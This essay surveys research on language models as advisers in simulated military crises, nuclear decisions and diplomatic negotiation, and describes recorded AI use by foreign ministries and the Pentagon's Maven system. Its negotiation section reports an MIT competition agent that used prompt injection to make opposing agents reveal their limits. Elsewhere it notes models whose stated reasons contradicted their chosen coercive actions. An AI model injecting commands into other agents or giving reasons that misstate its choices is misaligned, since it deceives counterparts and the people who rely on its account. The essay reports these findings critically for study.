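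GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation far more often, up to 45% of the time. A strategist quoted in the article attributes such differences to the people who build the models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta built both the small Llama 8B and the larger Llama 70B, and CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* lists the first among the escalatory models and the second among the restrained ones.

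All eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. The models could also misinterpret strategic terms. When the researchers asked one system about "deterrence in the Arctic", its answer treated deterrence as policing and raised the possibility of arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs.

CSIS did not say which answers were right, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether 17% is too low or 45% too high. Stefan Heumann, a German policy researcher, told Michigan Public that the 1938 Munich agreement, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Nazi Germany, looked like de-escalation at the time but led to catastrophe.

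Other researchers asked whether users could simply turn the escalation down. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B. They changed its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its likeliest next word, or added fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran ten simulations for each change:

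| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear strikes, which had occurred about six times in the ten unmodified games. Scores still rose over the 14 days whichever change the researchers made, but ended about 40% lower with the lowest temperature or the de-escalation request.

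These are large effects for such small changes. However, giving the model information about how crises escalate barely helped, while directly asking it to de-escalate helped a lot. This suggests that the model was following an instruction more than exercising better judgement. An officer who asked it for ways to show strength might have moved it just as far towards escalation. The game also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

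Elbaum and Panter call their experiment a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the models in the original study. It apparently escalated less. Without the changes, it averaged 6.4, compared with 9.8 for GPT-4 and 20.9 for GPT-3.5 in the original game, so the changes may have reduced escalation in a model that already escalated fairly little.

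A low escalation score is also a poor guide to who gets hurt. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* counted how often models chose to strike civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. In 90 simulated crises across three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all did so, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, with the study's index of simulated casualties rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

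The models could choose these strikes only because the researchers had included them as options. A target list that lawyers had reviewed should not include such targets. But if a system proposes its own targets, the commander does not have that protection, and the fourfold difference between Llama and Gemini matters a great deal.

### Games without a menu

Language models make it possible to run crisis games in which players can propose any action, as real officials can, instead of choosing from 27 options. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and Hullman, 2024), models responded to a crisis in their own words, and software measured how much their answers varied in meaning. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than the models' built-in randomness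 did. A fixed list of options is therefore not the only cause of unstable advice.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program that uses language models to run wargames. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, used it in April 2025 to study how people work with AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes the game. Six players, each with an assistant based on GPT-4o, developed a response to a geopolitical crisis. They chose the assistant's character from six types, including "Pacifist", "Aggressor", "Tactician" and "Strategist".

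The characters affected the advice. The Aggressor answered a request for military options with a detailed list of aggressive strategies, and the Tactician steered a general question about Ukraine towards the country's immediate role. This differs from Lamparth and colleagues' result, perhaps because Snow Globe gave the character to the adviser, while the earlier experiment gave the model descriptions of team members to imitate.

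A model's own tendencies could override the character it was assigned. In earlier trials, Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its character should have advised something else. Elbaum and Panter used a version of the same model, which is another reason to doubt that they had chosen a hard case.

Three-quarters of the players who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and all of them thought it seemed accurate. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. In the chat records, which are more informative, only one player asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. That player had much more experience than the others in writing instructions for AI.

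### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without any ranking. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps.

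At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents responded to nuclear moves by reducing their level of force only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice.

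Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior sharply. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight games with one. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but did so in every game with one. Payne concludes that a model that appears restrained under one time frame may be dangerous under another. The result is based on 12 games, and Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

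The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would therefore usually have lost territory. This may explain some of the violence, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games and lost them.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a scenario with an even stronger incentive to launch. The model advises a country that has nuclear weapons against one that has none. A launch guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions say the leadership expects to win. Touchent tested nine models with the same instructions in four languages, 30 times for each combination of model, language and situation.

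When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning and the strike was unnecessary, it launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in either situation, and GPT-5.2 launched in every run. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

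A further test with Claude Sonnet separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. In a scenario where a strike was unnecessary and the question was always in English, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Telling it to write out its reasoning in English more than doubled the launch rate, from 40% to 93%. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear war, and the model did use more moral vocabulary in Japanese. But nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the training data to check this.

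*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, produced less dramatic results. It put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models. CSIS produced the benchmark with Scale AI, a company that also develops decision systems for the US government. The researchers varied the country the model advised and the framing of the question, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

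Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five answers to a question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, even though only the order of the options changed.

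The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the framing did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This seems to reverse the earlier CSIS finding that models gave Western powers more escalatory advice, but that test covered foreign policy in general and used older models. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling the differences bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a small sample of answers, a quarter of those advising China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

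### Does the model escalate, or the game?

Rivera and colleagues, like Lamparth and colleagues, read their results as a reason for caution before armed forces rely on advice from language models. Elbaum and Panter consider calls to restrict such advice premature. They argue that studies that found high escalation used the models casually, and that better instructions and settings let users control the models' tendency to escalate.

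The games' designs support part of this reply. Payne's rules rewarded the more forceful side, Touchent made a nuclear launch the winning move, and Rivera and colleagues gave several countries conflicting aims. Percentages from these games do not predict how often a model would recommend a strike to a real government. Answer menus also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms-control cases, the models proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original menu had not offered. Some models may therefore have seemed to reject arms control only because the options were all-or-nothing.

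A game's design cannot explain why models behave differently in the same game. Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 received identical English instructions from Touchent, and one never launched an unnecessary strike while the other always did. The threefold difference between ERNIE and GLM also came from identical questions. These models cannot all be choosing the right level of force.

Changes in wording can also make models more or less likely to escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used a game about sovereignty over Greenland, in which a coercive framing raised the rate of escalatory actions from 10.7% to 28.6%. Even instructions that ask for restraint can make a model more aggressive. When Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more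 likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

Some models hardly respond to such changes. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased nuclear choices for only three of the eight models. A remedy that works on Mistral 7B may therefore have little effect on another model, or make it worse.

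Elbaum and Panter are right that simple changes can reduce escalation, but an armed force can rely on a change only after testing it on the model it uses. The more cautious researchers ask for something close to this. The experiments are weak evidence that language models are generally warlike, but much stronger evidence that their advice depends on choices the person receiving it may never see.

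### An adviser whose leaning nobody has declared

Suppose the general by the river asks a language model for three ways to respond to the armoured brigade. A procurement office chose the model, and a contractor wrote its standing instructions and set its temperature. All three options look sensible, but they are more forceful than those another model would have offered. The general cannot tell this from the text and has no list from another model to compare it with.

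The general still makes the decision and can be asked to explain it. But the general could hardly have known about the system's leaning, while the procurement office could have found it by testing. If the office did not test the system, or kept the results to itself, an inquiry should question the office as well as the general. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends routine testing and auditing to detect such biases. The tests would have to cover the installed system because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version. They would also need to be repeated after every update.

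The general could ask the same question several times, but this is only a partial check. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five on average, a general who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation. With five independent answers, the chance is still about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This variation also makes it hard to reconstruct events. An inquiry that asked the model the general's question again might get different advice, so it would need the original answer, the hidden instructions and the exact version of the model.

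The general also cannot rely on the model's stated reasons. In the Greenland game, Mistral Large 3 chose coercive actions while citing international norms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro offered dialogue in its explanation while choosing coercion. A check for false facts would have found nothing wrong with these explanations, so a staff officer would have to compare the recommended action with the reasons given for it.

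Snow Globe's labelled characters are one way to make an adviser's leaning visible. A commander who consults the "Aggressor" knows what kind of advice to expect, and a superior can ask why the commander did not also consult the "Pacifist". But a label is useful only if the model behaves as labelled, and Mistral 7B often did not. It is also unclear how much an adviser's leaning affects the final decision, because most of these studies recorded only what models chose, and the Snow Globe game did not compare its players with a group that had different advisers or none.

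## Negotiation experiments and diplomatic trials

Unlike the crisis games, an invented negotiation can have right answers, because researchers can decide in advance what each side would accept. They can then tell whether the players missed a possible deal and, if they reached one, which side did better. Real negotiators rarely learn the other side's limits, so trials in foreign ministries produce much weaker evidence than experiments do.

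### Six jobs in sensitive talks

A generative tool could brief a negotiating team, interpret, simulate the other side, propose compromise text, monitor compliance with an agreement, or do the bargaining itself.

Diplomats already use AI for briefing every day. StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026 and reached 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026). Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column, describes a searchable "second brain" that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built from transcripts and speeches, many of them his own.

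The use of AI for written translation is also routine. The British foreign ministry uses it, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (Malhotra, 2025). Live interpreting by AI is less settled. Companies are building it into earphones and glasses, but it still needs safeguards against leaks, according to *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center (Slunkin, 2025).

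AI simulations of the other side in a negotiation are being tested, mainly for training. Kruchoski (2026) reports in *Leading from the Edge* that ten teams of American diplomats spent six hours in autumn 2025 building AI tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. Most trials of AI-drafted compromise text take place in research institutes, although a Russian envoy has recommended the practice. Researchers are also testing whether software can monitor ceasefires, for instance by looking for tanks in a zone that both armies have agreed to leave.

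Using AI to bargain in diplomacy is only a proposal. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Michigan Public that AI systems might eventually start a negotiation and leave the final parts to people.

### Whether a deal exists

Negotiation theorists call the worst terms a side would accept its reservation point. Suppose ceasefire talks over the river turn on how far the armoured brigade will pull back. The western government needs a withdrawal of at least 10 km, and the eastern government will accept up to 18 km. Both would prefer any distance between 10 and 18 km to no deal, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. If *m* is the least that one side needs and *M* the most that the other will give, then

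width of the zone = *M* − *m*

and a deal exists unless the result is negative. Here the zone is 8 km wide.

A tool that advises the eastern government has to estimate *m* from speeches, past agreements and perhaps intelligence. If it estimates the western minimum at 20 km, it calculates a width of −2 km and reports that no deal exists. The war may then continue even though both governments would have signed a deal at 14 km.

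A smaller error costs less but is harder to notice. Suppose the eastern government can make one final offer, *x*, and its staff think the western minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere between *a* and *b*. A larger offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less of the 18 km unspent. If the government values each kilometre equally, its best offer maximises

(*x* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*) × (18 − *x*)

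which gives *x* = (*a* + 18) ÷ 2. With a range of 6 to 20 km, the best offer is 12 km. If a tool wrongly raises the bottom of the range to 12 km, the best offer becomes 15 km. The western government would accept either. The eastern government has given away 3 km for nothing, and will probably never find out.

Public statements are poor evidence of a reservation point because negotiators exaggerate. A government that needs 10 km may demand 25 km in every speech, and a language model's estimate based on those speeches would then be likely to be too high.

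Adding a second issue can create a zone of possible agreement where none existed. Perhaps the western government needs a 20 km gap if nobody patrols it, but only 10 km if international monitors do. Talks about distance alone then fail, but including monitors can make a deal possible. Theorists call this creating value, as distinct from claiming value, which means getting a larger share of whatever is available.

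### Machines bargaining with machines

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills in a competition run from MIT. Participants wrote instructions for agents, all based on the small model GPT-4o-mini, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. The agents haggled over the price of a chair in one scenario and negotiated a rental contract or a job offer in the others, where they could trade one term against another.

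Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and did better on all the main measures. When dominant agents reached a deal, they claimed more of the value but created less of it jointly. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were also more likely to end in deadlock.

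The agent with the best combined results prepared before making any offer. Its instructions were to work out its own priorities, its walk-away point and what the other side might want, and to keep this analysis hidden. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. It put commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they might offer, which in effect gave it their reservation points. Whenever an opponent then proposed something worse, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%, which kept it from winning the overall prize. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

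The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results. Participants chose their own wording, and those who thought of asking for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. The agents met only once, and the opponents' ratings came from language models, which may not resent bad treatment as a delegation would. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, as a country losing a war often does. Newer models are probably harder to trick, but a diplomat's AI assistant would face foreign intelligence services rather than competition entrants.

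Peace talks often have more than two parties. In a test by Abdelnabi and colleagues, six agents with secret scores negotiate five issues in a building project over 24 rounds. A deal passes if at least five agents reach their minimum scores, including two that hold vetoes. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues repeated the test with more models in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026). They confirmed that agents told to be greedy or obstructive made the group's results worse. However, the models' relative performance changed from game to game, so the test could not show which model negotiated best.

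The re-test also traced most of the apparent leaks of secret scores to a bug. When a model left out the marker around its public answer, the program showed its private notes to everyone. The leaks were therefore only partly the models' fault, but a delegation whose limits leaked that way would be just as badly off. The original program had other faults that could inflate success rates, such as counting an earlier offer as final when the last one was unreadable. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) treats the re-test as a warning about negotiation benchmarks in general, because a change of model or software settings can change the result.

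Professional negotiators in conflict zones told Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, that agreements often grow out of a series of small binding deals. Their benchmark, built partly from the position papers of a climate negotiation exercise, tests planning algorithms, not language models. Each player's payoff is

payoff = sum over all goals of (value of the goal to that player × share of the goal achieved)

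Players can make gradual progress toward some goals, as when each cleared minefield makes a road safer. Other goals are all or nothing. For example, a bridge may be safe only once both armies have left and the monitors have arrived. Players may have to accept early losses to reach this kind of goal.

Benac and colleagues compared methods that valued a half-finished agreement in different ways. One counted only immediate gains. Another assumed that a player's goals would be met anyway, which made it less likely to accept new commitments. A third assumed that other players would bring about harmful outcomes, so it favored securing gains early. None was best in every kind of game. The players also knew exactly what everyone else wanted, so the test did not involve estimating other players' goals, the step that went wrong in the river example.

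These results give a ministry little reason to assume that a tool that did well in trade talks will do well in ceasefire talks. Even *TradeWar* (October 2026), a benchmark in which agents negotiate over trade, states that its simplified setting is not meant for real policy recommendations.

### Statements drafted for a group

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the "Habermas machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and software predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticized the statement that won this simulated vote, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

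The participants were members of the public who had nothing to lose by agreeing. Newer work uses political parties' positions. According to *Digital Pantheon* (2026), models tested on a benchmark called PoliCon drafted consensus texts from 2,225 records of the European Parliament, and systematically favoured the dominant parties unless steered otherwise. Another language model scored the drafts, a method *Digital Pantheon* criticises as opaque.

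In a parliament, favouring the larger parties may only reflect who has the votes. But both sides have to sign a ceasefire, so a draft that favours the stronger army may drive the weaker one away. The mediator would also look partisan, even if they offered the draft in good faith.

### Strategic Headwinds

CSIS, the think tank behind the foreign-policy and nuclear benchmarks, has had language models draft a settlement for a real war. Its Strategic Headwinds series is meant to help policymakers prepare for talks on Ukraine, and the lab that runs it receives Pentagon funding for its work on AI and diplomacy. For CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers used retrieval-augmented generation to draw on 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. They asked a model what past agreements had in common, then what the articles said about Ukraine,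 then what might block a deal. Finally they asked for three draft agreements:

| Draft | Security | Territory | International role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Ceasefire and Russian withdrawal, no guarantees | Competing claims left open | None |
| Moderate | Also a buffer zone, a non-aggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality | Ukraine regains part of its land | Monitoring and technical help |
| Comprehensive | Also a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia | Russia recognises Ukraine's borders | As in the moderate draft |

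The drafts are well organised, but they largely ignore what each side would accept. Even the minimal draft calls for Russian forces to leave Ukraine, although CSIS notes that Moscow had been hardening its demands. The comprehensive draft has two countries at war promising to defend each other. The researchers saw that Ukraine and its allies might not accept this, and asked the model for an alternative. Any specialist would catch a mistake that size, but a buffer zone drawn 3 km too wide would be much harder to spot.

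The choice of data probably contributed. A collection of signed agreements shows what such texts usually contain, but it leaves out failed talks, so a model can't learn from it which terms helped produce an agreement. The model also generated the claim that agreements had increasingly emphasised human rights. But CSIS points out that mediators have grown more pessimistic about such provisions since 2010, and advises checking a model's historical claims against research.

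A later version, the Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator, tries to provide the missing estimate. UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Economist, reports that users enter their priorities, and the simulator drafts a deal and rates how acceptable the deal's provisions would be to the main parties. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* adds that the simulator's data include 374 agreements and records of experts playing through negotiations. CSIS could test the ratings by running the simulator on past talks that are not in its data and comparing the ratings with what each side accepted.

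In November 2025, CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* used findings from the series to compare the plan's provisions with those that surveyed experts had considered plausible. CSIS was commenting from outside the negotiations, and there is no public evidence that either delegation has used the simulator in them.

### Foreign ministries and mediators

Ministries have mostly measured time saved. In a State Department survey, 90% of StateChat's regular users said it saved them time. Those who disagreed mainly complained of poor answers or said that checking the output took longer than doing the work themselves. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helped pay for the chatbot, puts the savings at 20,000 hours a week across its main uses and projects nearly 2 million hours for 2026, but neither figure measures whether the briefs were accurate. The weekly figure would give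 only about 1 million hours in a year, so the projection must include other uses or rapid growth.

The State Department is exploring AI agents, which carry out several steps without a new request for each. Its acting chief AI officer, Amy Ritualo, said they could stress-test policies but would not make foreign policy decisions, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). She also said staff must understand that the outcomes "are owned by them".

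Negot[AI]tor, a tool now on trial, is specifically for negotiators. According to its page at ADST, the association that collects American diplomats' oral histories, it searches those histories and the official published record of US foreign relations for lessons that might apply to a current negotiation. It is meant to help users anticipate responses, but its sources are mostly American, so they record what Americans believed about the other side's limits, sometimes in recollections given years later. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) says the tools diplomats are building for themselves are not for high-stakes use.

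The British foreign ministry sets stricter limits. Malhotra (2026), in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, told Parliament that staff use AI for administration, research on particular subjects and filling in standard templates, but not to draft policy advice. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because an official who asks a model what the eastern government would accept is doing research, yet the answer may determine the advice before anyone starts drafting it. Michigan Public also reports that Britain is working on AI to plan negotiation scenarios.

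The United Nations used an AI platform called Remesh during the Libyan peace process in late 2020. According to Investor.bg, it collected and analysed the opinions of thousands of citizens and, because it worked on basic mobile phones and in local dialects, reached people whom ordinary consultations would have missed. Mediators learned from it what the public wanted, which helps in judging whether a settlement will last, but not what agreement the armed factions would sign.

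CSIS and the Doha Forum brought together more than 45 mediators and technology experts for *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds. Participants said fragmented information and the number of actors in a conflict put mediators under the most pressure, and they worried about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. Atalan and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios, and keeping mediators in control of it.

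### Reported use in real talks

There is little public evidence from actual negotiations, and it comes from people with an interest in the talks. On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for foreign investment, said that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". He described asking a model what an agreement might look like and then how the agreement could better reflect Russia's position, according to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*. Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main contacts with American envoys on Ukraine, but he did not say whether he had used AI in those talks, according to Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*. He spoke at a conference held by Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI. He also said leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world", according to AzerNEWS's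 *Dmitriev*.

The method he described is easy to copy. If both delegations ask a model to rewrite the same draft in their favor, they may exchange long, well-argued revisions without learning anything new about each other's limits.

In April 2026, US vice-president JD Vance said that Iran's first ten-point peace proposal was "probably written by ChatGPT" and had been thrown away immediately. ABP Live's *Did Iran Use ChatGPT For 10-Point Proposal?* reports the remark as a claim. Vance also attributed an early proposal to "little more than a random yahoo in Iran", but CNN reported that it came from Iranian officials and that state media had presented it as Tehran's framework for the talks. Nobody has shown that a chatbot wrote any of it. The episode suggests a drawback of using such tools, because a government can now dismiss a proposal it dislikes as machine-made, and the other side will find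 it hard to prove otherwise.

### What negotiators might gain and lose

Slunkin, a former diplomat, argues for wider use of AI. A model could search decades of cables, treaties and intelligence reports and show a delegation which concessions the other side had once considered. Diplomats could also test proposals against a simulated opponent and find a misstep before making it in the actual talks. The volume of paper in multi-party talks is itself a strong argument for using AI. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics involved 55,000 public comments and the positions of 193 countries, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026).

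Mark Freeman directs the Institute for Integrated Transitions in Spain, which favours early, limited ceasefires and framework agreements over long, comprehensive talks because positions harden quickly once many people have died. He told Michigan Public that AI could make this approach even faster. AI could plausibly speed up the paperwork, but it is less clear that governments would also decide faster, and hurried delegations have less time to check estimates.

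Slunkin also imagines a "virtual twin" of the other negotiator. After thousands of simulated rounds, the software might recommend mentioning a 1963 treaty, together with an oil project and a compromise on prisoners, to make a deal 34 percent more likely. That figure would mostly reflect how the simulation was built. If the twin's minimum is wrongly set at 20 km, it will reject 18 km in every round, and the repetition will make the mistake look like strong evidence. Andrew Reddie, who directs a security research lab at Berkeley, warns that AI tools will not help with an unprecedented situation. He also points out that American adversaries can train models on far more public information about the United States than it can gather about them.

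Building trust and reading people are harder to automate than paperwork. The German researcher Stefan Heumann argues that personal relationships between leaders can change the course of a negotiation and that AI cannot replicate them. Slunkin expects that models will eventually read facial expressions and signs of deceit from video. But a wrong reading could do more harm than no reading, because a negotiator who believes the other side is lying may reject a sincere offer. Delegations may also say less if they know AI is analysing their faces.

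Leaks could do the most damage. If the eastern government learned that its opponent would settle for 10 km, it could offer exactly that and keep the other 8 km of the zone. A negotiating limit can leak through the company that hosts a model, through a fault like the one in the six-party game, or through prompt injection, such as hidden text in a draft the other side sends for comment. The State Department spent about a year on the security approval that lets StateChat handle sensitive but unclassified material. Negotiating limits in a war are normally classified, so that approval would not cover them.

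A drafting tool can also produce text that nobody fully chose. Suppose a model writes that forces will leave "the vicinity of the river", each delegation's own model polishes the sentence, and both delegations accept it because it reads well. Diplomats sometimes use vague wording on purpose to postpone a dispute, but here neither side chose to, and they discover the vagueness when a patrol stops 4 km from the bank and they disagree about whether it has complied.

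### Who answers for a bad concession

Ministers usually give negotiators instructions with limits, negotiators report back, and ministers approve the text, which a parliament may have to ratify before it binds the state. Suppose the eastern ambassador relies on the tool's inflated estimate and offers 15 km when 12 km would have been enough. If the instructions allowed up to 18 km, the ambassador has obeyed them, and a parliamentary committee could question the minister who set the limit. If the offer had been 19 km, the ambassador would have to explain it first, but a minister who then approved the text would also have to answer for it.

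So investigators can usually identify who made the decision and a body that can question them. This chain of approval fits Ritualo's rule that staff own the outcomes and Balakrishnan's view that one can delegate work but not responsibility. It may be decades before the western archives open and show whether anyone could have known better, but a committee can still ask how the ambassador treated the estimate: what it was based on, whether it came with a range, whether anyone who knew the western negotiators disagreed, and whether the ministry had ever tested the tool.

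Ratification is a weak check on a single concession. Legislators normally vote yes or no on the whole agreement, and few would restart a war over 3 km. Many ceasefires take effect without a parliamentary vote. A minister with a day to approve a text is under similar pressure, especially if refusing it means reopening every other clause.

A state can seldom undo the mistake through international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke an error only if it concerned a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that was an essential basis of its consent, and only if the state did not contribute to the error by its own conduct. Overestimating what the other side would hold out for is ordinary bad bargaining rather than an error of this kind, whether a person or a model made the estimate.

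A delegation could require a named official to explain every clause of a machine-drafted text before anyone signs it, including why the wording is there and what it obliges each side to do. If the official can say only that the model generated a clause, the minister cannot explain it to parliament. The ministry would also have to keep the prompts and earlier drafts, which would create another secret file that could leak.

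Ministries can test an AI tool's estimates of reservation points before real talks by checking them in training exercises, where instructors set every side's limits. They could give the tool to half the teams, then compare how many deals each group missed and how many kilometres of territory it gave away. A minister could then be asked to explain sending a delegation out with a tool that had failed such an exercise or never been through one, without waiting for the archives to open.

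## Recorded use in armed forces and intelligence services

No public source gives a full list of where armed forces and intelligence services use AI. The United States is the best documented, where the Pentagon has to ask Congress for money and officials often describe their software at conferences. Much less is public about Israel, and less still about Ukraine and China. The amount of public evidence about a country is therefore a poor guide to how much AI its forces use.

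### Maven, from drone video to a general platform

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over and built a much broader platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. American forces used Maven during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 and to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022.

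In October 2022 the Pentagon was dividing up Project Maven, and an official said Congress was holding up the transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Wider use came with a five-year contract awarded in May 2024 (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It allowed the Pentagon to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The contract was worth $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article puts the investment in Maven at $13 billion, but the article gives $13.4 billion as the Pentagon's budget for all AI and autonomy.

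In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, a status that gives it a stable place in the budget. His memo put the Army in charge of the contracts and moved oversight from NGA, the imagery agency, to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. In November the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America. An inquiry into an old Maven error may therefore first have to establish which office was in charge at the time.

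Officials say use of Maven has grown quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). But NGA told Congress in March that its part of Maven had over 30,000 active users, and Tom's Hardware put the total at more than 20,000. The figures may count different things, such as all account holders or only regular users.

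Maven has also spread beyond intelligence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that personnel used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). He named logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting as further uses, according to Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley*. A mistake in a shared database could then reach supply and targeting officers at the same time, but so could a correction.

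The Marine Corps used to restrict Maven to certain commands and to the military's secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a licence effective 1 October 2026 lets all Marine commands, including the reserves, have accounts on any network their staff may use. In the month before an August training summit, about 5,500 Marines used Maven, roughly 3% of the active force. The corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

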